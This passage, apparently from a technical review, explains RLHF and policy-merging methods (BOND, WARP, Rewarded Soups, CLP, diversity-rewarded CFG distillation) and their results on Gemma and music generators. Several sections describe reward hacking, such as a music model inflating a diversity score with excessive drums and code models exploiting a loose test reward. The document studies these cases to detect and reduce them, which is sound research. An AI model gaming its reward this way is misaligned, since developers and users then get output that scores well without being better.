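For N = 8, the best possible answer is eight times as likely as under the reference model. An answer that beats 90% of the others is 3.8 times as likely, and a median answer is one-sixteenth as likely. The exact formula replaces the factor N with a smaller number when duplicates are common.

This distribution also solves an ordinary RLHF problem. Setting r = log u and β = 1/(N − 1) in the optimal RLHF policy, π_ref(y) · exp(r/β), gives π_ref(y) · u^(N−1), which is the best-of-N distribution up to a constant. Choosing N therefore sets the strength of the KL penalty, with β = 0.14 for N = 8 and β = 0.016 for N = 64.

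The reward log u depends only on how an answer ranks, so an answer that comes first with an extremely high score gets the same reward as one that narrowly comes first. It also penalises bad answers more than it rewards good ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.3 to the reward, while moving from the median to the top adds only 0.7. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make reward hacking less likely, but they did not test this. Like Fu and colleagues' PAR, the reward limits the effect of extreme scores, but this does not help if the reward model ranks a bad answer first.

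### Two directions of KL divergence

The policy then has to move towards the best-of-N distribution, and the result depends on how training measures the distance between them. BOND uses the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted average of the KL divergence in both directions:

J = (1 − w) · KL(π_BoN ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ π_BoN)

Suppose the target gives each of two good answers half the time and never gives a bad one. A policy that always gives the same good answer has an infinite divergence in the first direction, called forward KL, but only 0.69 in the second, called backward KL. A policy that gives each good answer 45% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time has a forward KL of 0.11 and an infinite backward KL. Minimizing only forward KL can therefore leave some bad answers, while minimizing only backward KL can reduce variety.

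Minimising forward KL amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the answers that best-of-N selects, while minimising backward KL amounts to RL with the reward log u and a KL penalty.

Sessa and colleagues tested three values of w on XSum, using the entailment classifier from the 2023 summarisation paper as the reward. With N = 8 and w = 0.5, the policy came close to the target in both forward and backward KL. Its answers ranked about as high as those from training on backward KL alone, and higher than those from training on forward KL alone.

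### A moving anchor

A large N makes BOND need a lot of compute and makes it sensitive to errors in estimating u. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by repeating the process with a small N. Taking the best of two answers, each of which is already the best of two, is the same as taking the best of four. After ten rounds, the policy should match best-of-1,024, although no step compares more than two answers.

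Each round needs a reference model to improve on, which Sessa and colleagues call the anchor. In the practical version of the algorithm, J-BOND, the anchor moves a little at every step:

1. For each prompt, draw one answer from the policy and two from the anchor.
2. Make the better of the anchor's two answers more likely under the policy. This reduces forward KL.
3. Give the policy's own answer a reward of −log 16, or about −2.8, if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. Apply an RL update with a KL penalty towards the anchor. This reduces backward KL.
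4. Move the anchor's parameters slightly towards the policy's: θ_anchor ← (1 − η) · θ_anchor + η · θ, with η = 0.02 in the main experiments.

The number 16 makes the average of the crude reward in step 3 match log u for a median answer. A median answer scores below both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −2.77/4 = −0.69, which is log 0.5.

On Gemma 7B, an open Google model, Sessa and colleagues compared the gradually moving anchor with one that jumped to the current policy every 50 steps. Both runs reached the same reward, but the gradual anchor kept the policy closer to the original model. J-BOND also achieved more reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, which was sensitive to the strength of its KL penalty, did at any of four strengths from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND's reward and KL divergence both kept rising steadily without a fixed penalty strength.

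Repeated best-of-two sampling should make KL grow steadily. The divergence of best-of-N is about log N − 1 for large N, so each doubling of N adds about 0.69. Sessa and colleagues accept that too large an N eventually causes over-optimisation, but the process has no natural stopping point, so a developer using J-BOND still has to decide when to stop.

The rewards in this comparison came from the same reward model used to train the policies. The result therefore shows that J-BOND efficiently raises that model's scores, but not that people would prefer J-BOND's answers at a given KL divergence.

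### WARP: averaging policies

A month before BOND, several of Cideron's colleagues published *WARP* (Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies), another method with a moving anchor (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024). Cideron was not an author. WARP averages the weights of policies, as WARM does for reward models, and does so at three points in training.

During RL, the KL penalty pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own past parameters instead of the SFT model, which gradually loosens the original constraint. A strong penalty fixed to the SFT model stopped the reward from rising early on. Removing the penalty led to reward hacking, with the KL divergence reaching 200 within about 1,000 steps.

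Next, WARP merges policies from separate RL runs that used the prompts in different orders. The runs move the parameters from the starting point in directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Averaging two equally long moves at right angles gives a move only 71% as long as either one, which leaves the merged model closer to the start. WARP instead uses spherical interpolation, which keeps the full length. The merged policy had a higher reward than either original, but also a slightly higher KL divergence.

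Finally, WARP moves the merged policy part of the way back:

θ = (1 − η) · θ_start + η · θ_merged

As η decreases, KL falls by a larger proportion than reward, so the resulting models have a better trade-off between the two than the RL runs. Another round can then start from the model with η = 0.3.

Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on Gemma 7B and compared the resulting model's answers with those of Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, two open models from the French company Mistral. In the table, a score of 0 means no preference, and 0.5 means that Gemma's answers were "slightly better" on average.

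| Gemma 7B version | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.0 release | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 1.1 release | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| REINFORCE with moving anchor | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, one round | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three rounds | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The first round of merging brought most of the improvement, and progress stopped after the third. Three rounds of two policies took 46,000 training steps, about five times the 9,000 in a single run, so some of the gain may have come from extra training. The model trained with WARP also beat Gemma 1.1 on standard tests, scoring 66.8% against 55.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

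Ramé and colleagues already used the largest reward model they had, so they could not check the policy with a larger one. They warn that this reward model, which WARP does not correct, tracks human preferences only near the SFT model and can be hacked further away.

### Use in Google's Gemma models

Google adopted BOND before publishing it. According to Sessa and colleagues, Google used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1, the coding model CodeGemma 1.1, and RecurrentGemma, which has a different architecture. Gemma 1.1 did much better than Gemma 1.0 in the comparison with Mistral, but other parts of the training may also have changed between the two releases.

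All three methods appear in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on which dblp lists Cideron as twelfth author. After pretraining, the Gemma team trained the models to imitate a larger one and then applied RL "based on improved versions of BOND", WARM and WARP. The report does not explain the improvements. Sources of reward included code execution results, checks against the correct answers to mathematics problems, and weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback.

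Gemma 3 scored much higher than its predecessor, Gemma 2. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, the 27-billion-parameter version had a preliminary rating of 1338, against 1220 for Gemma 2 at the same size. That gap implies Gemma 3 would win about 66% of direct comparisons. On the MATH test, the score rose from 55.6% to 89.0%.

It is impossible to say how much of this came from BOND, WARM or WARP, because the pretraining data, architecture, imitation stage and rewards had also changed, and the Gemma team did not report a version of Gemma 3 trained without one of the three methods. The team's experiments that varied one component at a time covered the architecture, the handling of long texts and images, and the size of the model being imitated.

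The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the model's post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Ramé, Ferret and Sessa are among the core contributors, but Cideron is not listed. The report does not name BOND, WARM or WARP, so it is unclear from the report which of them Google still used.

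## Steering between objectives, and between quality and diversity

The researchers set each MusicRL model's balance between text adherence, audio quality and listeners' tastes before training. A user who wants a closer match to the prompt, or more surprising music, cannot change it afterwards. Chatbots have the same problem, since some people want cautious answers and others want complete ones.

The standard solution is to train a separate policy for each weighting of the objectives. With two rewards, each policy maximises (1 − μ)·R₁ + μ·R₂ for a different μ between 0 and 1. Covering that range in steps of 0.1 takes 11 training runs. With the same step size, three rewards take 66 runs and four take 286. A coarser grid needs fewer runs but can miss good policies, because a small change in preferences sometimes changes the best policy a great deal.

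### Rewarded Soups

Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed mixing the policies instead of the rewards. Cideron was not an author. The method needs only one training run per reward:

1. Start from one fine-tuned model and train a separate policy on each reward.
2. Interpolate the parameters: θ = (1 − λ)·θ₁ + λ·θ₂.
3. Set λ to the weight the user gives the second reward, or try several values on sample prompts and keep the best.

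The method rests on two hypotheses. The first extends linear mode connectivity to rewards. On each reward, the mixed policy should score at least the weighted average of the two original policies' scores. The second, stronger hypothesis is that the mixtures form the Pareto front, so no policy from the same training procedure could beat a mixture on one reward without doing worse on another.

Ramé and colleagues tested both on tasks ranging from summarisation to simulated walking. In one, they trained LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, to summarise news with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The mixtures beat the weighted average of the two policies, and their front had nearly the same shape as the front from many separate runs. Measured by the area between the front and an ideal point, where lower is better, Rewarded Soups scored 0.367 and separate training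 0.340. On Reddit posts, Rewarded Soups did better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186 for separate training.

With image generators, a mixture could beat a specialist on the reward that specialist was trained on. Adding 10% or 20% of a model trained on one aesthetic score to a model trained on another improved the second model on both scores. Results were weaker when the rewards measured how well a model located small, medium and large objects in pictures. An equal mixture of the three specialists only matched the model they had all started from.

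Mixing also does not fix a faulty reward. Ramé and colleagues warn that letting each user choose a personal mix could reinforce people's biases, so they favour personalisation within limits.

### How interpolation can miss the best compromise

The second hypothesis can fail even when the first one holds. Suppose a policy has only two parameters, x and y, and the rewards are

R₁ = −x² − 9y²

R₂ = −9(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

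Training on R₁ alone gives x = 0, y = 0, and training on R₂ alone gives x = 1, y = 1. The policy halfway between them scores −2.5 on both rewards. This is better than the two policies' average score of −5 on each reward, so linear mode connectivity holds. But training on an equal mix of the two rewards gives x = 0.9, y = 0.1, which scores −0.9 on both.

This happens because R₂ depends mostly on x and R₁ mostly on y. A good compromise sets each parameter to suit the reward that depends on it most, but interpolation moves both together. Ramé and colleagues derived a bound on the loss for quadratic rewards like these, but they had no general guarantee for real networks.

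### Conditional Language Policy

In *Conditioned Language Policy* (CLP), Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), including Cideron and Ramé, train one model to handle every balance between objectives. They later changed "Conditioned" in the title to "Conditional".

During training, the algorithm draws a random weighting w of the rewards, gives it to the model along with the prompt, and scores the answer by that weighting. In outline, the objective is the ordinary RLHF objective averaged over weightings:

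maximise E_w [ E[w₁r₁ + w₂r₂] − β · KL(π_w ‖ π_ref) ]

Here π_w is the policy given the weighting w. After training, a user supplies the preferred weighting and the same model adjusts its behaviour.

The model can receive the reward weights w either in its prompt or through a direct change to its parameters. For example, a model can hold a separate set of attention parameters for each reward (attention layers are the parts of a language model that relate each token to earlier ones) and mix the sets in proportion to w before it answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes CLP as a framework that takes the second approach, feeding the reward weights into the attention layers.

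Rewarded Soups mixes parameters in a similar way, but only after training. CLP scores the mixed model during training, so it can adjust each set of parameters until the combinations work well. In the two-parameter example, this would let training move away from the straight line between the specialists.

Wang and colleagues report that CLP's models Pareto-dominated the best existing methods for training on several objectives, doing at least as well on every objective and better on some. Rewarded Soups still has a practical advantage when a developer adds a new reward, because it requires training only one more policy, while a CLP model needs further training to learn the new trade-offs.

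Several later methods also train a single steerable model. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues at Google, some of whom also worked on CLP, developed MO-ODPO. It puts the objectives' weights in the prompt and learns from comparisons between the model's own answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* adapts the same conditioning methods to let a user set how risk-averse the model should be. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) stores the steerable part in low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters.

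### Why RLHF makes outputs more alike

Diversity is a harder objective to add, because RLHF tends to reduce it. Robert Kirk and colleagues (2024) showed a significant loss of diversity in language models. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, also lists low entropy as a characteristic of RLHF models, meaning they concentrate probability on fewer outputs.

The formula for the optimal RLHF policy explains part of this. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two answers, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9. With a KL weight of 0.05, the optimal policy gives the first answer about 7 times (e²) as often as the second. With a weight of 0.01, the ratio is about 22,000. A difference in reward that no reader would notice can therefore nearly eliminate an answer. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) cites a paper whose title makes the same point, that KL-regularised RL "is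 designed to mode collapse".

Music generators lose variety for a second reason, classifier-free guidance (CFG), which developers use to make outputs follow the prompt more closely. A generator gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. CFG runs the model twice at every step, once with the user's prompt x and once with an empty or negative prompt x⁻, such as "Bad audio quality." It then combines the two logits:

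z = γ · z(x) + (1 − γ) · z(x⁻)

With γ = 1, this is the ordinary model. With γ = 3, the formula becomes 3·z(x) − 2·z(x⁻), which favours tokens that are more likely under the real prompt than under the negative one. If two tokens both have a logit of 2 under the real prompt, the ordinary model is equally likely to choose either. If their logits under the negative prompt are 1 and 2, CFG changes their logits to 4 and 2, and the first becomes about 7 times as likely as the second.

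Classifier-free guidance (CFG) doubles the compute needed for generation, and stronger guidance makes the outputs more alike. *Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that CFG and RL both made image generators' outputs less diverse, and that putting less weight on the RL reward restored some diversity but reduced the gain in preference scores.

### Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation

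Cideron returned to diversity in *Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation* (Cideron, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2025), first released in October 2024. The method trains a music generator to match the quality of CFG without running the model twice, and adds a reward for variety. Training starts from MusicRL-R, the MusicRL model trained on the two automatic rewards.

The first part is distillation. The teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model using CFG with γ = 3, and the student is the same model without CFG. The student generates music, and training reduces the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's probabilities at every token. Because the student generates the music itself, it learns to correct its own mistakes. The student matched the teacher's quality scores, but after 1,000 steps its diversity had also fallen to the teacher's level.

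The second part is RL with a diversity reward. For each prompt, the student generates two pieces, y₁ and y₂. An embedding model E turns each into a list of numbers, and the reward is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists:

r_D(y₁, y₂) = 1 − E(y₁)·E(y₂) / (‖E(y₁)‖ ‖E(y₂)‖)

The reward is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The network E learned from four-second clips to place extracts from the same recording close together and extracts from different recordings far apart. In QD-RL, Cideron's earlier method for training varied agents, someone had to specify which outcomes counted as different. Here E determines which outputs count as different, and a single model has to produce the variety.

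A diversity reward is computed from a pair of outputs, while REINFORCE normally uses a separate reward for each output. Training can still raise or lower the probability of y₁ according to r_D(y₁, y₂), because y₂ is sampled independently from the same policy. Cideron and colleagues also tried groups of four and eight pieces per prompt with the same total batch size, but pairs gave the most diversity.

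The full objective is

maximise −KL(student ‖ teacher) + β · diversity

where β is now the weight on diversity, not the KL weight of earlier formulas. The researchers trained models with β = 0, 5, 10 and 15. Higher values gave more diversity and somewhat lower quality.

They then used the idea behind Rewarded Soups to interpolate between the quality-focused model (β = 0) and the diversity-focused one (β = 15). Diversity changed roughly in proportion to the mix, but quality stayed above the straight line between the two models. The mixtures beat the models trained with β = 5 and β = 10, so two training runs gave a better range of trade-offs than training a separate model for each trade-off. Averaging all four models did slightly better.

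Distillation fixes the strength of guidance at γ = 3, and interpolation does not let users adjust it. Cideron and colleagues suggest training with CLP if developers want to keep that control.

### What human raters heard

The automatic quality score combined MusicRL's text-adherence and user-preference models, so the researchers also had people rate the music. Raters compared the quality of clips from two models on about 100 prompts. To assess diversity, they listened to a pair of clips from each model on 50 prompts and judged which pair was more varied. Three raters judged each comparison. The table shows how often each model won against the starting model with CFG, counting a tie as half a win.

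| Model | Wins on quality | Wins on diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model without CFG | 32% | 78% |
| Distilled, β = 0 | 50% | 48% |
| Distilled, β = 15 | 41% | 73% |
| Half-and-half merge | 51% | 57% |

The first two rows confirm that CFG improves quality but reduces variety, and that distillation copies both effects. The merged model kept CFG's quality and appeared to recover some variety, while using half as much compute as CFG to generate.

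The evidence for that last gain is weak. The 57% comes from 74 wins, 53 losses and 23 ties. If the 150 ratings were independent, the margin of error would be about seven points, and the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 64%. But three raters heard the same clips, and if they always agreed, there would be only 50 independent results and a margin of about 13 points. Cideron and colleagues report p-values of 0.023 and 0.016 from two statistical tests, but neither result would be significant after a strict correction for the ten pairs of models they compared. The evidence for the β = 15 model's 73% is much stronger, with 100 wins and 30 losses.

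On quality, 105 wins against 96 losses is consistent with no difference, and the margin of error of about five points (eight if raters always agreed) makes a large difference unlikely. The study therefore gives good evidence that the diversity reward works against CFG's narrowing, and weaker evidence that the merge offers more variety without lowering quality.

### How the model exploited the diversity reward

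The β = 15 model had a diversity of 0.60 as measured by the embedding model, against 0.46 for the starting model without CFG. Raters were evenly split between the two, with 57 wins for the β = 15 model, 56 for the starting model and 37 ties. Cideron and colleagues identify this as reward hacking. Some outputs had excessive background drums, probably because drums counted as a large difference between clips in the embedding model.

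The merged model shows a similar mismatch. Its automatic diversity score was 0.44, almost the same as the starting model's 0.46, but raters preferred the starting model for diversity 72% of the time. In both comparisons, the embedding model overrated the diversity of music from a policy trained on its scores, or from a mixture containing such a policy. It was more reliable for models that had not been trained on its scores. The CFG and β = 0 models both scored 0.32, and raters also found them about equally varied.

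The score still matched human judgement better than a common alternative, the entropy of the next-token probabilities. The β = 15 model had entropy as low as the CFG model's, although raters found its music much more varied. A model can put most of the probability on a small number of tokens at each step and still produce very different pieces, because a few early choices can change the rest of the music.

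Some of the extra variety may have come from following the prompt less closely. As β increased, the text-adherence score fell, while the user-preference score hardly changed. Scores on CLAP, another measure of text adherence, were almost the same for all the models, so it is uncertain how much adherence declined. Cideron and colleagues suggest making the embedding model ignore drums, learning a diversity measure from human judgements, or using several measures for features such as voice, key and tempo.

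### Later tests of diversity rewards

In *DRAGON*, Bai, Casebeer and colleagues (2025) optimised diversity in a different kind of music generator, a diffusion model, which starts from noise and gradually removes it. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. Eight identical clips score 1, and eight completely different ones score 8. Sets of eight clips from Cideron's β = 15 model had an average Vendi score of 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the CFG model.

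A score for a whole set does not show which clips raised or lowered it. DRAGON therefore generates two batches and labels the higher-scoring one positive and the other negative. It then tries swapping clips between them, one pair at a time, and keeps each swap that raises the positive batch's score. Training makes the model more likely to produce clips like those in the final positive batch and less likely to produce clips like those in the negative one.

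Bai and colleagues applied this to 20 rewards, including the Vendi score, and the trained models beat the original on their target reward 81% of the time on average. That figure measures gains in the reward, which Cideron's experiment had shown can differ from what people hear. In DRAGON's listening test of quality, one model that wasn't trained on human preferences won 61% of comparisons.

A language model can easily earn a diversity reward by writing nonsense, since two pieces of nonsense can be very different from each other. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite training examples, guards against this by counting diversity only among rewrites that still do the task correctly. Each valid rewrite earns a reward for the variety it adds to the group. If fewer than two are valid, the diversity reward is zero. A check like this would not have caught the pieces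 with too many drums, because they are still valid music.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also combines the two goals in one RL procedure for text. *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (2026) changes the guidance instead, so it needs no separate diversity reward. In molecule generation, a version of CFG that accounts for a reward function raised rewards about as much as many steps of RL, without reducing diversity. Distilling it into the model for 50 steps made later RL faster. Longer distillation helped little more, and the policy eventually broke down.

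### Extrapolating beyond the trained models

Rewarded Soups stays between its trained policies. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, went past them to suppress a form of reward hacking in code. They trained one model with a loose reward, which ran a program only on small tests, and another with a strict reward, which ran every test. The loose reward encouraged slow programs that would fail on large inputs. They then combined the two models:

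θ = θ_loose + α · (θ_strict − θ_loose)

Values of α between 0 and 1 interpolate between the loose and strict models, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond the strict one. CFG does the same with logits, since its formula is equivalent to z(x⁻) + γ · (z(x) − z(x⁻)).

On hard programming problems, raising α reduced the number of programs that ran out of time or memory. But wrong answers became more common, and the share of problems solved stayed almost flat for α between −0.5 and 1.5. Extrapolation did make correct programs faster. On 141 medium and hard problems that both models solved, programs from the model with α = 2 ran 1.14 times as fast on average as the strict model's. At extreme values of α, the output often became unusable.

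Zheng and colleagues could build this steering direction because they knew which behaviour to remove and had tests that detected it. Cideron's team had no test for the drums and found them by listening.
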